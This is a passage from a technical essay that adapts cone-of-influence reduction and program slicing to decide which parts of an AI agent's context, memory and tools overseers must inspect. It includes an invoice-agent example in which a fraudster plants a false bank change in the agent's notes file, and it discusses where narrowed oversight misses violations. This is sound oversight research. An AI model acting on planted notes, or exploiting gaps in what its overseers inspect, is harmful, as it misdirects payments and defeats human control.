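# Using dependency analysis to decide what overseers of an AI agent must inspect

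## What an overseer of an AI agent has to inspect

Dependency analysis is a family of methods for working out which parts of a system can affect which others. Engineers who verify chips and software have used it for decades to reduce how much they have to check. If they can prove that part of a design cannot affect the property they care about, they drop that part and check the rest. Two of the main methods are cone-of-influence reduction, which works on a system described as variables with update rules, and program slicing, which works on source code.

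AI agents raise a similar problem of size. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, sending messages or paying bills. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or an automated monitor, has to judge whether the agent kept to its rules, and every run produces a lot of material. The question is whether the overseer can use the methods from verification to work out which parts of an agent's state, context and tools can safely go uninspected.

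The proposal combines two bodies of research that have developed mostly separately. Verification researchers have proofs, but these are about circuits and programs whose rules anyone can read. Researchers who study agents rely on logs, experiments and interviews, and rarely prove anything. Most of the evidence comes from one field or the other, and applying it across fields takes some care.

### How an agent runs

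A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, called the harness, which runs a loop. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for that call, including instructions, descriptions of the available tools, documents and the record of earlier steps. If the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as read a file or make a payment, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop stops when an output contains no tool call or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

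Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that evaluation should cover the whole configuration, written S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment in which the tools act, and the user or institution that delegates the task. Changing the set of commands or the layout of the feedback can change what the agent does even when the model stays the same, so an overseer who inspects only the model misses part of the cause.

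Some of the material also remains after the loop ends. A note that the agent saves on Monday can be in its context on Thursday. Zhu and Cai distinguish the conversation context from memory of earlier episodes, a task record that lets an interrupted job resume, and lasting authority to act. The cause of a payment made today may therefore be in a run that finished last week.

### Why reading everything is impractical

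The best current figure for the length of real runs comes from GitHub, where developers can give coding tasks to an agent that works in the cloud. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 of these sessions, the latest from September 2026, and counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per session with a non-empty log. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent, so the average may not apply to other agents. But *Interlock* (2026), which concerns long tasks for agents, reports a similar mean of 42.1 tool calls over 32,370 runs that ended normally. Those runs averaged about 84,300 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and one in twenty exceeded 171,000. At roughly four tokens to three words, the average run is about 63,000 words, or about four hours of reading. That time is only a rough guide, because much of the text will be code and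 tool output that a reader would skim or read slowly.

An overseer also has many runs to inspect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the company's heaviest users were generating more than 60 hours of agent activity a day, spread over several agents at once. One person could not watch that much activity, even full time.

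Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they oversee AI agents, and then surveyed 115. Several interviewees said they skip the reasoning that agents display, or give up on it, because there is too much of it or it takes too long to read. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip this reading because of time, fatigue or overload, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Even short permission requests can be too numerous to review. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

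These are self-reports from volunteers in one industry, and 67.0% of the same respondents said they do check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. So people still read, but selectively. They look more closely when a task seems important or risky, and less closely once the agent has performed well a few times or when a deadline is near. Most (73.9%) review the changes the agent made, but only 26.2% watch which files it reads. These are sensible ways to ration attention, but none of them depends on whether the skipped material could have changed the outcome. Even if the agent has been reliable in the past, a file it opened in its second step can determine a payment in its fortieth.

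A second model could do the reading without tiring, and 39.1% of the respondents already use another tool or agent to check the work. But then somebody has to judge the second model, and public documents offer little help with that. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and the independence of whoever or whatever validates the work in only 4. Companies may well have controls that they do not publish, though the sample favored sources with plenty of technical detail. Summaries do not help much either, since a short report of a long run can hide the step at which the decisive action took place, as Shi and DiFranzo point out.

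### An agent as variables and rules

Dependency analysis needs a description of the agent as a list of variables, each with a rule that gives its next value. Anything that can differ from one moment or one run to the next counts as a variable, including a file, the result of a tool call or the number on a payment order. The variables are x₁ to xₙ. A state s gives every variable a value, and the rule for xᵢ is a function fᵢ that takes s and returns the value of xᵢ after the next step. Some variables, such as an incoming email, get their values from outside, and their rules permit any value.

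In this description, the language model is one very large rule that takes everything in the context as input and outputs text. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same context can lead to different outputs. In principle, the description can include the random draw as another variable, which makes the output a fixed function of the context and the draw.

The variable xᵢ depends on xⱼ if fᵢ returns different values for some pair of states that differ only in xⱼ. This definition also covers events that may not occur. For example, if the account paid can have the value "none", that variable depends on whatever determines whether a payment happens. A dependency graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each dependency. Following the arrows backwards from the variables named in a property gives the property's cone of influence, which is the set of those variables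 and everything they depend on, directly or indirectly.

The definition covers all pairs of states, so one pair can prove that a dependency exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every pair. Nobody can do that by trial when the variable is a page of text. Verification tools instead check which variables appear in the rule, since a variable that does not appear cannot directly affect the result. They keep every variable that does appear, even though some may not matter (x has no effect on y in y = x − x). This analysis is called an over-approximation because it may include irrelevant variables but never leaves out a relevant one.

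That promise holds only if the written rules match the agent that actually runs. If the graph is missing a real dependency, called a hidden coupling, an analysis based on that graph will give a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

### An agent that pays invoices

For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might have seven variables. The invoice text arrives from outside. The vendor table lists the company's vendors, with an id and a bank account for each. The vendor id and the account paid get their values during the run. The other three are a calendar, a notes file that the agent keeps between runs, and a chat message from a colleague. Developers could build this agent in at least three ways that differ only in two rules.

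| | Rule for the vendor id | Rule for the account paid |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | code extracts it from the invoice text | code looks up the vendor id in the vendor table |
| Version 2 | none; nothing uses the id | a language model writes it, with the invoice text, vendor table, calendar, notes file and chat message in its context |
| Version 3 | a language model chooses it, with the same five things in its context | code looks up the vendor id in the vendor table, and makes no payment if the id is unknown |

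In version 1, too, an id that is missing from the table causes an error and no payment goes out.

A property is the exact statement the overseer wants to check, and two are useful here. The strong property is "the account paid is the one listed for the vendor named in the invoice". The weak property is "the account paid is in the vendor table". If the agent pays the wrong vendor but that vendor is in the table, only the weak property holds. If it pays an account that isn't in the table, both fail.

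Suppose an invoice comes in from a firm called Alder Printing, and the notes file contains a line, perhaps planted by a fraudster, saying that Alder has changed banks and giving a new account number. Version 1 pays the account in the table, because neither of its rules takes the notes file as an argument. Version 2 may pay the new number, which would violate both properties. Version 3 cannot pay a number outside the table. But if the line said that Birch Supplies now handles Alder's billing, and Birch is also in the table, its model might choose Birch's id. That payment would violate the strong property but satisfy the weak one.

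An overseer can apply either property to a single finished payment or to every payment that the agent could make. Checking a finished payment needs no dependency analysis. The overseer reads the invoice, finds the vendor in the table, and compares the listed account with the bank's record. But by then the money has gone, and Shi and DiFranzo count a checkpoint after payment as too late. To know in advance that the agent's payments will satisfy the property, the overseer has to identify what could change which account the agent pays.

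### When it is safe to leave something out

Let V be the set of all the agent's variables and K the subset that the overseer keeps. Narrowing the check from V to K is sound for a given property if a clean result on K guarantees a clean result on V. Even when the narrowing is sound, the check on K may find a problem when the whole agent has none.

A scope can therefore fail through a missed violation or a false alarm. The overseer of version 2, in which the model writes the account number itself, could miss a violation even after testing the agent on a thousand invoices with the real vendor table. Suppose the overseer leaves the notes file empty during the test because notes seem unrelated to payments, and all thousand payments are correct. When the agent goes into use, the file contains the line about Alder's new bank, and the agent sends the money to the wrong account. A larger test with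 an empty notes file would not have helped, because the account the agent pays depends on what the file contains.

In version 1, an overseer can get a false alarm by leaving out the code that extracts the vendor id and conservatively assuming that the id can take any value. The strong property then appears to fail, because the invoice could be from Alder while the id is Birch's. If the extraction code is correct, this failure exists only in the reduced description, and the overseer has to bring the code back in to rule it out. The same assumption does no harm when checking the weak property, because the lookup can only return an account from the table, whichever id it receives.

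Verification researchers generally accept false alarms so that they never miss a violation. That is reasonable when a machine does the checking, but less obviously so when people do. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but a third of the study's own respondents admitted that they had become less careful with such requests over time. An overseer who has dismissed the last fifty alarms is more likely to miss a real one. A scope can also be sound and save no work. Keeping every variable is sound for any agent, and it may be the only choice that anyone can justify in version 2, where all the text goes to the model and the model writes the account.

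## Cone of influence: definition, proof and premises

Cone-of-influence reduction is a technique from model checking, in which a program explores every state that a design can reach and reports any that violates a property. The main obstacle is the number of states, which can be as high as 2ⁿ for a design with n on/off variables. Removing ten variables can therefore make the search about a thousand times smaller. *Counteracting State Explosion Problem II* (Salvo, 2020) gives two aims for any such reduction. The new model should be much smaller, and computing it should take much less time than checking the original. The cone of influence is quick to find because this only requires looking at which variables each rule mentions. *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking* (Biere, Clarke and colleagues, 1999) reports that several people seem to have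 discovered it independently.

### Finding the cone

Suppose a system has variables V = {v₁, …, vₙ} and an equation vᵢ' = fᵢ(V) for each one, where the prime marks the value after the next step. Let P be the set of variables named in the property. The cone of influence of P is the smallest set C that meets two conditions:

- C contains every variable in P.
- If C contains vᵢ, it also contains every variable that fᵢ reads.

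*Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) gives this definition for one variable at a time. The cone of a property is the union of the cones of its variables. The reduced model keeps only the equations for the variables in C.

We compute C in rounds, starting with C₀ = P. Each round forms Cₖ₊₁ by adding to Cₖ every variable that appears in the equation of some member of Cₖ. We stop when a round adds nothing. This takes at most n rounds, since every round before the last adds at least one variable. The result is the smallest possible set because the second condition forces each addition.

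A program can find C by searching the dependency graph backward from the variables of P. It first puts those variables in C and on a to-do list. Then it repeatedly takes a variable off the list, follows the arrows that lead into it back to their sources, and adds any source not already in C to both C and the list. C is complete when the list is empty.

The search handles each variable and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. But Loiacono, Palena and colleagues point out in *Fast Cone-Of-Influence Computation and Estimation in Problems with Multiple Properties* that the total time can become quadratic when there are many properties, because separate searches revisit the same parts of the graph. Their alternative traverses the graph once and gives each node a string of bits, one per variable, to record which variables lead to it. This takes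 linear time but quadratic memory. The difference hardly matters to an overseer with three rules for one agent, but it does in hardware, where some of the 24 designs in their tests had more than 1,000 properties.

### A three-bit counter

Berezin and colleagues illustrate the definition with a circuit that counts from 0 to 7 and starts again. Kofroň, in *Abstractions and Symmetries*, uses the same counter with these equations:

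v₁' = not v₁

v₂' = v₁ xor v₂

v₃' = (v₁ and v₂) xor v₃

"Xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The variable v₁ is the lowest digit, so it flips at every step. v₂ flips when v₁ is 1, and v₃ flips when v₁ and v₂ are both 1. With the values written in the order v₁v₂v₃, the counter starts at 000, goes through 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011 and 111, and then returns to 000.

| Variable in the property | Variables its equation reads | Cone | States in the reduced model | Cycle |
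|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | v₁ | v₁ | 2 | 0 → 1 → 0 |
| v₂ | v₁, v₂ | v₁, v₂ | 4 | 00 → 10 → 01 → 11 → 00 |
| v₃ | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 | the full cycle |

The cone of v₁ does not contain v₂, even though v₁ affects v₂, because a cone includes only variables that can affect the property being checked. For a property about v₂, such as "v₂ keeps returning to 1", the checker can drop v₃ and check four states instead of eight. Deleting the last digit from each of the full model's eight states gives the four-state cycle twice, so v₂ behaves the same way in both models.

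Dropping a variable inside the cone can make a false property pass. Suppose an engineer removed v₁ and fixed its value at 0 to keep the second equation usable. Then v₂ would start at 0 and never change, so the property "v₂ is always 0" would pass, even though the real counter violates it at the second step. Testing the invoice agent with an empty notes file can fail in the same way, because it holds a relevant variable at one harmless value.

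### Why the reduction gives the same answer

The guarantee applies to properties written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how values change over time. Its formulas combine statements about the present, such as "v₂ is 1", with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until".

Let M be the full model, M′ the reduced model for a cone C, and φ a temporal-logic formula that mentions only variables in C. The theorem is that M satisfies φ if and only if M′ does. Kofroň states it for CTL, a temporal logic that can also express that a run with some feature exists. The theorem is stronger than sound narrowing requires, because a sound narrowing may produce false alarms, whereas here the full model violates φ whenever the reduced model does.

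The proof uses a relation called a bisimulation. Here, two models are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that paired states give the same values to the variables in the cone, and each model can match any step the other takes, ending in another pair.

The proof pairs a state s of M with a state s′ of M′ whenever they agree on every variable in C. With the cone {v₁, v₂}, for example, the counter states 010 and 011 both pair with 01. Each initial state of M pairs with an initial state of M′, and vice versa, because the initial states of M′ are those of M with the variables outside C deleted.

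Now suppose M takes a step from s to t. For each vᵢ in C with an equation, the value in t is fᵢ(s). C contains every variable that fᵢ reads, because the search added them. Since s and s′ agree on C, fᵢ(s) = fᵢ(s′). If a variable in C is an outside input with no equation, M′ can give it the same value that M did. M′ can therefore step from s′ to a state t′ that agrees with t on every variable in C.

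The other direction is similar. If M′ steps from s′ to t′, then M can step from s to a state with the same values as t′ in the cone, because the same equations produce them. The variables outside the cone take the values their own equations give. This requires every deleted equation to give a value. A circuit's equations always do, but deleted code might run forever and prevent the next step, which is one reason program slicing needs extra care.

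Repeating the argument step by step shows that every run of M, including infinite runs, has a counterpart in M′ with the same cone values at every moment, and vice versa.

The last step of the proof is to show that matching runs satisfy the same formulas, by building up φ from its parts. Matching runs agree at every moment on simple statements such as "v₂ is 1", and therefore also on combinations of these with "not", "and" and "or". If they agree on a statement A at every moment, they also agree on "next A" (A holds one step later) and "always A" (A holds now and at all later steps). The same reasoning covers "eventually" and "until". A run that violates a formula in one model therefore has a matching run that violates it in the other, so a claim that every run satisfies a formula, or that some run does, has the same truth value in both models.

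In *The Right Tools for the Job*, Gordon, Kaufmann and Ray (2010) also checked a proof of the theorem by computer, using two proof-verification programs, ACL2 and HOL4. Their proof covers formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describe single runs and must hold on every run. An earlier proof in ACL2 alone was awkward because LTL refers to infinite runs, while ACL2 can only handle finite objects. That proof considered only runs that eventually repeat in a cycle. Gordon and colleagues instead used ACL2 to show that the reduced model is bisimilar to the original, and HOL4 to show that bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas. The ACL2 part covers a working program that computes the reduction as well as the mathematical definition. The result relies on both proof checkers and the link between them being correct, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge.

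### The cone of an invoice agent

Version 1 of the invoice agent uses only ordinary code and is simple enough to search by hand. The search starts with the three variables that the strong property mentions: the account paid, the vendor table and the invoice text.

The rule for the account paid reads the vendor table, which is already in the set, and the vendor id, which is new. The rule for the vendor id reads only the invoice text. The invoice text comes from outside and the vendor table doesn't change during the run, so neither adds another variable. The search stops with four variables, leaving out the calendar, the notes file and the chat message.

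If each of the seven variables had only ten possible contents, the full model would have ten million states and the reduced model ten thousand. It is more useful for a human overseer to know that the contents of the three removed variables don't affect whether the strong property holds. The overseer still has to check the four remaining variables and the two rules that connect them, because a faulty extraction rule could pick the wrong vendor whatever the notes contain.

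The weak property accepts any account in the vendor table. Its search starts with two variables but ends with the same four, which is more than the overseer needs to inspect. This is because the cone contains everything that might change *which* account the agent pays, including changes that cannot make the property fail. The overseer could instead treat the vendor id as a free input, which the analysis allows to take any value, and leave the invoice text and the extraction code uninspected.

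These results depend on version 1's short, readable rules. The same search includes much more when a language model with all five items in its context chooses the vendor or writes the account number.

### Five premises

The theorem is about two mathematical models. To apply it to a working agent, an overseer needs five premises:

1. Every update rule is known. If nobody can say how the agent computes the account paid, the search has no list of variables to add. The cautious response is to assume that the unknown rule reads everything, but then the cone may include the whole system.

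2. Each rule's list of inputs is complete. Suppose the extraction code also consults a saved list of vendor nicknames that is missing from its description. Two states that agree on the four listed variables could then lead to different payments, and the step in the proof from s = s′ on the cone to fᵢ(s) = fᵢ(s′) would fail.

3. Nothing outside the model writes to its variables. An accountant who corrects the account number by hand after the lookup adds a second source for that value. Outside influence is acceptable when the model declares a variable as an input and allows it any value, as it does for the invoice text.

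4. The property is fully expressed in named variables. "The agent pays the firm that really did the work" fails this test, since none of the seven variables records who did the work. Even "the vendor named in the invoice" needs a definition that covers an invoice with one firm's letterhead and another firm's name beside the bank details.

5. The real system behaves as the model says. The company might have installed an older version of the lookup code, or the software that runs it might have a fault.

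The premises overlap. For example, the accountant's correction breaks premise 3, but it also breaks premise 5 because it makes the real system depart from the model. The premises are still worth separating because an overseer would check them in different ways, such as reading the code for premise 2 and looking at who has permission to edit the payment order for premise 3.

Chip designers are well placed to meet the first two premises because they write the equations and then build the circuit from them. Gordon and colleagues' theorem assumes a well-formed circuit, with an equation for each variable, and a formula whose variables all lie in the cone. A program can check both conditions. Someone describing an existing agent has to derive the equations from the system instead, and has no comparable way to check that they are complete.

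### The bounded version on a PowerPC processor

Biere and colleagues tested the reduction on five control circuits from a PowerPC processor that Motorola was designing. They checked 20 safety properties, which are properties that must hold at all times. Each latch in these circuits stores one bit, so it is a state variable. Inputs are signals from outside the circuit.

| Circuit | Latches before | Latches in the cone | Inputs before | Inputs in the cone |
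|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbc | 209 | 150 | 479 | 242 |
| ccc | 371 | 77 | 336 | 207 |
| cdc | 278 | 119 | 319 | 190 |
| dlc | 282 | 119 | 297 | 170 |
| sdc | 265 | 113 | 199 | 121 |

The figures for dlc and sdc apply to most of their properties, but one property of sdc had a cone of just 23 latches (9% of the latches) and 15 inputs. The cones in bbc kept 72% of the latches, so the saving varies a lot, even between parts of the same chip. SMV, an older model checker, was given an hour for each property and finished only one of the 20, the one with the 23-latch cone.

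The study's main tool was a bounded model checker, which searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. It makes a separate copy of every variable for each moment from 0 to k. This permits a smaller cone, because a variable may matter at only some moments.

Biere and colleagues' example has five variables, with x₁' = 1, x₂' = x₁, x₃' = x₂, x₄' = x₃ and x₅' = x₄. Initially x₁ is 0 and the others are 1, so the 0 moves one place along the row at each step. The property is that x₄ is always 1. The ordinary cone removes only x₅. If the checker looks for a violation only at step 3, it can find it with four equations, because x₄ at step 3 comes from x₃ at step 2, which comes from x₂ at step 1, which comes from x₁ at the start. Using the ordinary cone would take sixteen equations, for four variables at four moments.

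The bounded cone's advantage over the ordinary cone shrinks as the search gets longer. At k = 1, the bounded cone reduced the average problem from 6,790 to 3,762 clauses (the elementary conditions the solver must satisfy together), a 45% reduction. At k = 20, the reduction was 4%, because nearly every variable in the ordinary cone can affect the property within that many steps.

The same idea applies to one payment by version 1 of the invoice agent. If the agent looks up the account at the second step, later changes to the vendor table cannot affect the account returned. But a bounded search has to begin from the right initial state. Motorola's designers knew the value of every latch after the processor powered on, whereas an agent starts each run with whatever earlier runs and people have left in its files. The overseer must therefore inspect the vendor table as it stood at the start of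 the run, or allow for every state it could have been in.

The experiment also shows that free inputs can cause many false alarms. Biere and colleagues did not model the rest of the chip, so they let each circuit's inputs take any values. This is safe for properties that must always hold, because if no input can cause a violation, then no real input can. But the checker reported violations of 12 of the 20 properties, and after consulting the designers they concluded that all of them seemed to require impossible inputs. They proposed writing down what each circuit assumes about its inputs and then checking that the neighboring circuits fulfil those assumptions, while avoiding circular arguments. An overseer could likewise assume that every account in the vendor table is genuine, provided somebody checks the process for adding vendors.

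### When relevance depends on timing

The ordinary cone is static: the checker computes it before the search begins and uses it throughout. That can be wasteful when several processes run at once, because the order of their steps can determine whether a value matters. Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues, in *On-the-fly Cone-of-Influence Reduction for Model Checking Concurrent Software*, a paper from 2025, give a small example with two processes that share the variables x and y:

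| Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|
| set x to 1 | copy x into y |
| set y to 1 | set x to 0 |
| check that y is 1 | |

Each process performs its steps in order, but the computer may switch between processes at any point. The property concerns y, and process 2 copies x into y, so the static cone contains x and the checker has to evaluate every statement that changes x.

In some orders, the check does depend on x. Suppose process 1 sets x and y to 1, and then process 2 copies x into y just before the check. The check passes because x was 1, so the statement that set x mattered. But if process 2 makes its copy at the very beginning, no remaining statement reads x, and process 1 can set x to any value without affecting the check. A static analysis has to give one answer that is safe for both orders, so it keeps x.

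Telbisz and colleagues' method instead determines which statements are relevant during the search. Before evaluating a statement, the checker looks for a chain of later uses that leads from its result to a condition that could still run. If there is no such chain, the checker skips the calculation and, if it is still tracking the variable being assigned, allows that variable any value. The method may keep some irrelevant statements because its estimate of which statements can still run errs towards including too many. Telbisz and colleagues proved that the method never hides an error that the program can reach.

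They tested the method on 598 concurrent C programs from a standard collection, using their verification tool, Theta. It simplified 19.6% of statements on average. Compared with the static cone, it cut the time spent calculating successor states (those that can come next) by 29.9% under one way of abstracting the programs and by 31.8% under another. Total processor time fell by only 3.7% and 14.6%, because calculating successors is just part of the work. The number of programs solved rose slightly, from 332 to 334 and from 352 to 358. The benefit was far larger on a program they designed to suit the method, where the static version handled up to 9 processes within the time limit and the on-the-fly version handled 257.

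An overseer of version 1 faces a similar question if colleagues can edit the vendor table while the agent is working. Before the agent runs, the overseer has to allow for an edit before the lookup, so the editing process belongs in the scope (and, under premise 3, in the model). After the payment, a reliable log can show that an edit came after the lookup and didn't affect the payment. The edit may still affect the next invoice, because an agent that runs every day will read the vendor table again, whereas x in the two-process example becomes irrelevant because the program will never read it again.

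## Program slices: branches, endless loops and conditioning

The cone of influence suits circuits, where every variable updates at every step. Ordinary software runs one statement at a time, so it can skip a statement or get stuck before reaching it. Program slicing deals with this by selecting statements instead of variables.

Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defined a slice by what it computes. The user first chooses a slicing criterion, which consists of a statement i and a set of variables V. The criterion picks out one record from each run, namely the values of V each time the program is about to execute i. A slice is any executable program that meets two conditions:

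- It comes from the original program by deleting zero or more statements.
- Whenever the original halts on an input, the slice also halts on that input and gives the same record.

The second condition does not cover inputs on which the original program runs forever. Weiser excluded them because nobody can guarantee that a slice will run forever whenever the original does.

Every program is a slice of itself, so the aim is to find a small one, but no algorithm can always find the smallest. In Weiser's example, one branch of a program performs a calculation that doesn't involve x and then sets x to 1. The smallest slice for the final value of x includes "set x to 1" only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every possible calculation. Slicing tools therefore over-approximate. When a program calls code that the tool cannot analyze, the tool must treat that code as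 reading and changing every variable it can reach.

An overseer derives the slicing criterion from the property being checked. Bandera's *Program Slicing*, which describes part of a toolset for checking Java programs, recommends starting from the statements that can directly affect whether the property's basic claims are true. For the invoice agent's strong property, the criterion is the statement that makes the payment, with the account paid, the vendor table and the invoice text as variables.

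### Slices for one run

Weiser's slices are static, meaning they hold for every input on which the program halts. In *Dynamic Program Slicing*, Korel and Laski (1988) introduced the dynamic slice, which only has to reproduce the chosen values for one input. They intended it for debugging, where a programmer already has a run that went wrong and wants to find the cause.

Their example is a program that sorts a list by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining number to the front. Given the list (2, 4), it never writes to the second position because the smaller number is already in front. The dynamic slice for the final value in that position has just two statements, one that reads the list and one that outputs it. A static slice also has to allow for the list (4, 2), where the program changes the second position, so it includes the sorting loops.

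A dynamic slice is therefore useful for explaining a finished payment, but it doesn't show which files could affect the next one. It can even leave out part of the explanation. In the sorting run, the program checked whether 4 was smaller than 2, and it wasn't. The slice omits this comparison, even though the opposite result would have changed the second position.

Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent also checked each account it looked up against a list of suspended accounts, and switched to a backup account if it found a match. Someone deletes Alder's old account from the list by mistake, so the agent pays that account. The dynamic slice contains the lookup and the payment but not the list, because the check found no match and changed nothing. A static slice contains the list, because a match would have changed which account the agent paid.

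### The dependence graph of a small program

Most slicing tools work from a program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement and an arrow for each dependency between statements. Chalupa and Strejček, in *Evaluation of Program Slicing in Software Verification*, illustrate it with a program that reads n numbers and finds the smallest and the largest. In plain words, it works like this (lines 8 and 14 of the code contain only closing brackets):

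```
 1  read n
 2  set i to 0
 3  as long as i is less than n, repeat lines 4 to 13:
 4      read c
 5      if i is 0:
 6          set min to c
 7          set max to c
 9      if c is less than min:
10          set min to c
11      if c is greater than max:
12          set max to c
13      add 1 to i
15  print min
16  print n
```

The graph has two kinds of arrow. A statement is data dependent on another if, in some run, it reads a value that the other wrote. Line 3 reads i, which comes from line 2 the first time and from line 13 after that, so it depends on both. A statement is control dependent on a branch if that branch is the nearest point at which the program could skip the statement. Line 10 runs only if the test on line 9 succeeds, so it is control dependent on line 9.

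| Line | Data dependent on | Control dependent on |
|---|---|---|
| 1: read n | – | – |
| 2: set i to 0 | – | – |
| 3: loop while i < n | 1, 2, 13 | – |
| 4: read c | – | 3 |
| 5: is i 0? | 2, 13 | 3 |
| 6: set min to c | 4 | 5 |
| 7: set max to c | 4 | 5 |
| 9: is c < min? | 4, 6, 10 | 3 |
| 10: set min to c | 4 | 9 |
| 11: is c > max? | 4, 7, 12 | 3 |
| 12: set max to c | 4 | 11 |
| 13: add 1 to i | 2, 13 | 3 |
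| 15: print min | 6, 10 | – |
| 16: print n | 1 | – |

(The table omits the loop test's dependence on its own earlier result, which never adds anything to a slice.)

To find the slice for line 15, we follow the arrows backward. Line 15 depends on lines 6 and 10. These depend on lines 4, 5 and 9, which depend on lines 2, 3 and 13, and line 3 depends on line 1. The search stops there, leaving out lines 7, 11, 12 and 16, so the slice finds the smallest number without keeping track of the largest.

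A cone of influence for the same program would be larger than the slice. Describing the program as variables with update rules requires an extra variable that records which line comes next. Every other variable's rule depends on this extra variable, because a variable changes only when the program reaches a line that assigns to it. The extra variable's own rule depends on everything that a branch tests, including max. The cone of min therefore contains all the variables. The slice can drop max because the program goes on to line 13 whether or not the test on line 11 succeeds.

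### Loops that never end

The slice for line 16, which prints n, contains only lines 1 and 16. The program reaches line 16 only if the loop ends, but the slice leaves out the loop because the standard definition of control dependence covers only paths that reach the end of the program.

A stricter definition, called non-termination sensitive control dependence, also counts endless routes. A statement depends on a branch if one choice there guarantees that the statement runs, while another allows a route, possibly endless, that never reaches it. Under this definition, both print statements depend on line 3, and the slice for line 16 grows to lines 1, 2, 3, 13 and 16. It contains the loop test and the counter but not the work done inside the loop.

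The choice of definition determines what a check of the slice guarantees. If a program enters an endless loop just before a statement that would cause an error, standard slicing can delete the loop, and the checker then raises a false alarm about an error the real program never reaches. But standard slicing cannot hide a reachable error. If the original program reaches an error, every deleted loop on the way must have ended, so the slice reaches the error too, with the same values.

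Strict slicing avoids these false alarms, but it can delete a loop only if the loop is not on any route to the slicing criterion. It also needs a correct implementation. The strict definition appeared in 2005, and *Fast Computation of Strong Control Dependencies* (Chalupa, Klaška and colleagues, 2020) showed that the original algorithms for computing it could give incorrect results.

Whether standard slicing is safe also depends on the property being checked. "The agent never pays an account outside the table" rules out an error, so deleting a loop is safe. But suppose the property is "The agent eventually pays every invoice", and the agent waits in a loop for a vendor table that never becomes available. A standard slice can drop that loop and make the payment appear to go through. To check whether loops end, *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (2026) uses a separate slice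 for each loop, built around the loop's test and the statements that can leave or restart it. Each result applies only to its own loop.

A crash in a deleted statement, like an endless loop, stops the original program before it reaches the criterion. *Relaxed Slicing* handles both cases with a weaker guarantee instead of a larger slice. On the statements that the slice keeps, the original run matches the beginning of the slice's run, and matches all of it if the original ends without an error. So if the slice has an error on some input, the original either has the same error on that input, fails earlier, or never ends.

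Deleting an assumption can also cause false alarms. Chalupa and Strejček give a three-line example in which x can be any number, the second line assumes that x is positive, and the third checks that x is positive. The assumption only reads x, so the check is neither data nor control dependent on it. If the slicer removes the assumption, the check fails. They therefore treat every assumption as an additional slicing criterion. This keeps some irrelevant assumptions, but the drawback is usually small because most assumptions are at the start of the program, where they limit the inputs. The overseer's assumption that every listed account is genuine belongs in the scope for the same reason.

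*Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) gives these guarantees useful names. A slice is verification-witnessing if the original program passes the check whenever the slice does, which is what sound narrowing requires. It is error-witnessing if any error in the slice is also in the original. For an error that must never occur, a standard slice is verification-witnessing but not error-witnessing. An overseer can therefore use it to clear an agent, but not to prove that the agent did something wrong.

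### Slicing 6,571 C programs

Chalupa and Strejček tested both kinds of slicing in 2019 on 6,571 C programs from a verification competition. Each program had a marked error location, and it was already known whether any run could reach it. They ran five verification tools on every program without slicing, with standard slicing and with strict slicing, allowing 15 minutes of processor time per attempt.

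In the table, each cell gives the number of programs without slicing, with standard slicing and with strict slicing, in that order.

| Tool | Correctly judged safe | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 673 / 976 / 841 | 13 / 44 / 14 | 72 / 75 / 71 |
| DIVINE | 727 / 804 / 799 | 1 / 35 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| KLEE | 799 / 1,364 / 1,102 | 0 / 43 / 4 | 45 / 46 / 4 |
| SeaHorn | 2,222 / 2,460 / 2,264 | 580 / 627 / 589 | 23 / 32 / 21 |
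| SMACK | 2,165 / 2,076 / 1,984 | 235 / 282 / 259 | 2 / 5 / 3 |

KLEE benefited most. Standard slicing let it clear 565 more safe programs but led to 43 false alarms, while strict slicing let it clear 303 more with 4 false alarms. The extra false alarms under standard slicing came mostly from deleted endless loops, as the theory predicts. Chalupa and Strejček consider standard slicing worthwhile because a tool can try to reproduce each reported error in the original program and discard those that fail. Their experiment did not include that step.

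Standard slicing should never hide a reachable error, yet the number of missed errors rose slightly for four of the five tools. Chalupa and Strejček mention that incorrect answers may come from bugs in the tools, bugs in the slicer or wrongly labeled programs. The tools also gave more answers overall with slicing, so they had more chances to be wrong. KLEE missed 45 errors even without slicing, so an overseer has to consider whether the checker is reliable as well as whether the scope is sound.

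Slicing didn't always help. KLEE found fewer of the real errors with slicing, because the slicer ran out of memory on about 40 very large programs. SMACK judged fewer programs safe with slicing, apparently because it is tuned to answer "safe" shortly before the competition's time limit if it has found no error. Most of the affected runs crashed before giving that answer. The gains were largest on Linux device drivers and on programs generated from models of products such as elevators. Most of the other programs were small and had little code to remove.

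### Conditioning links independent causes

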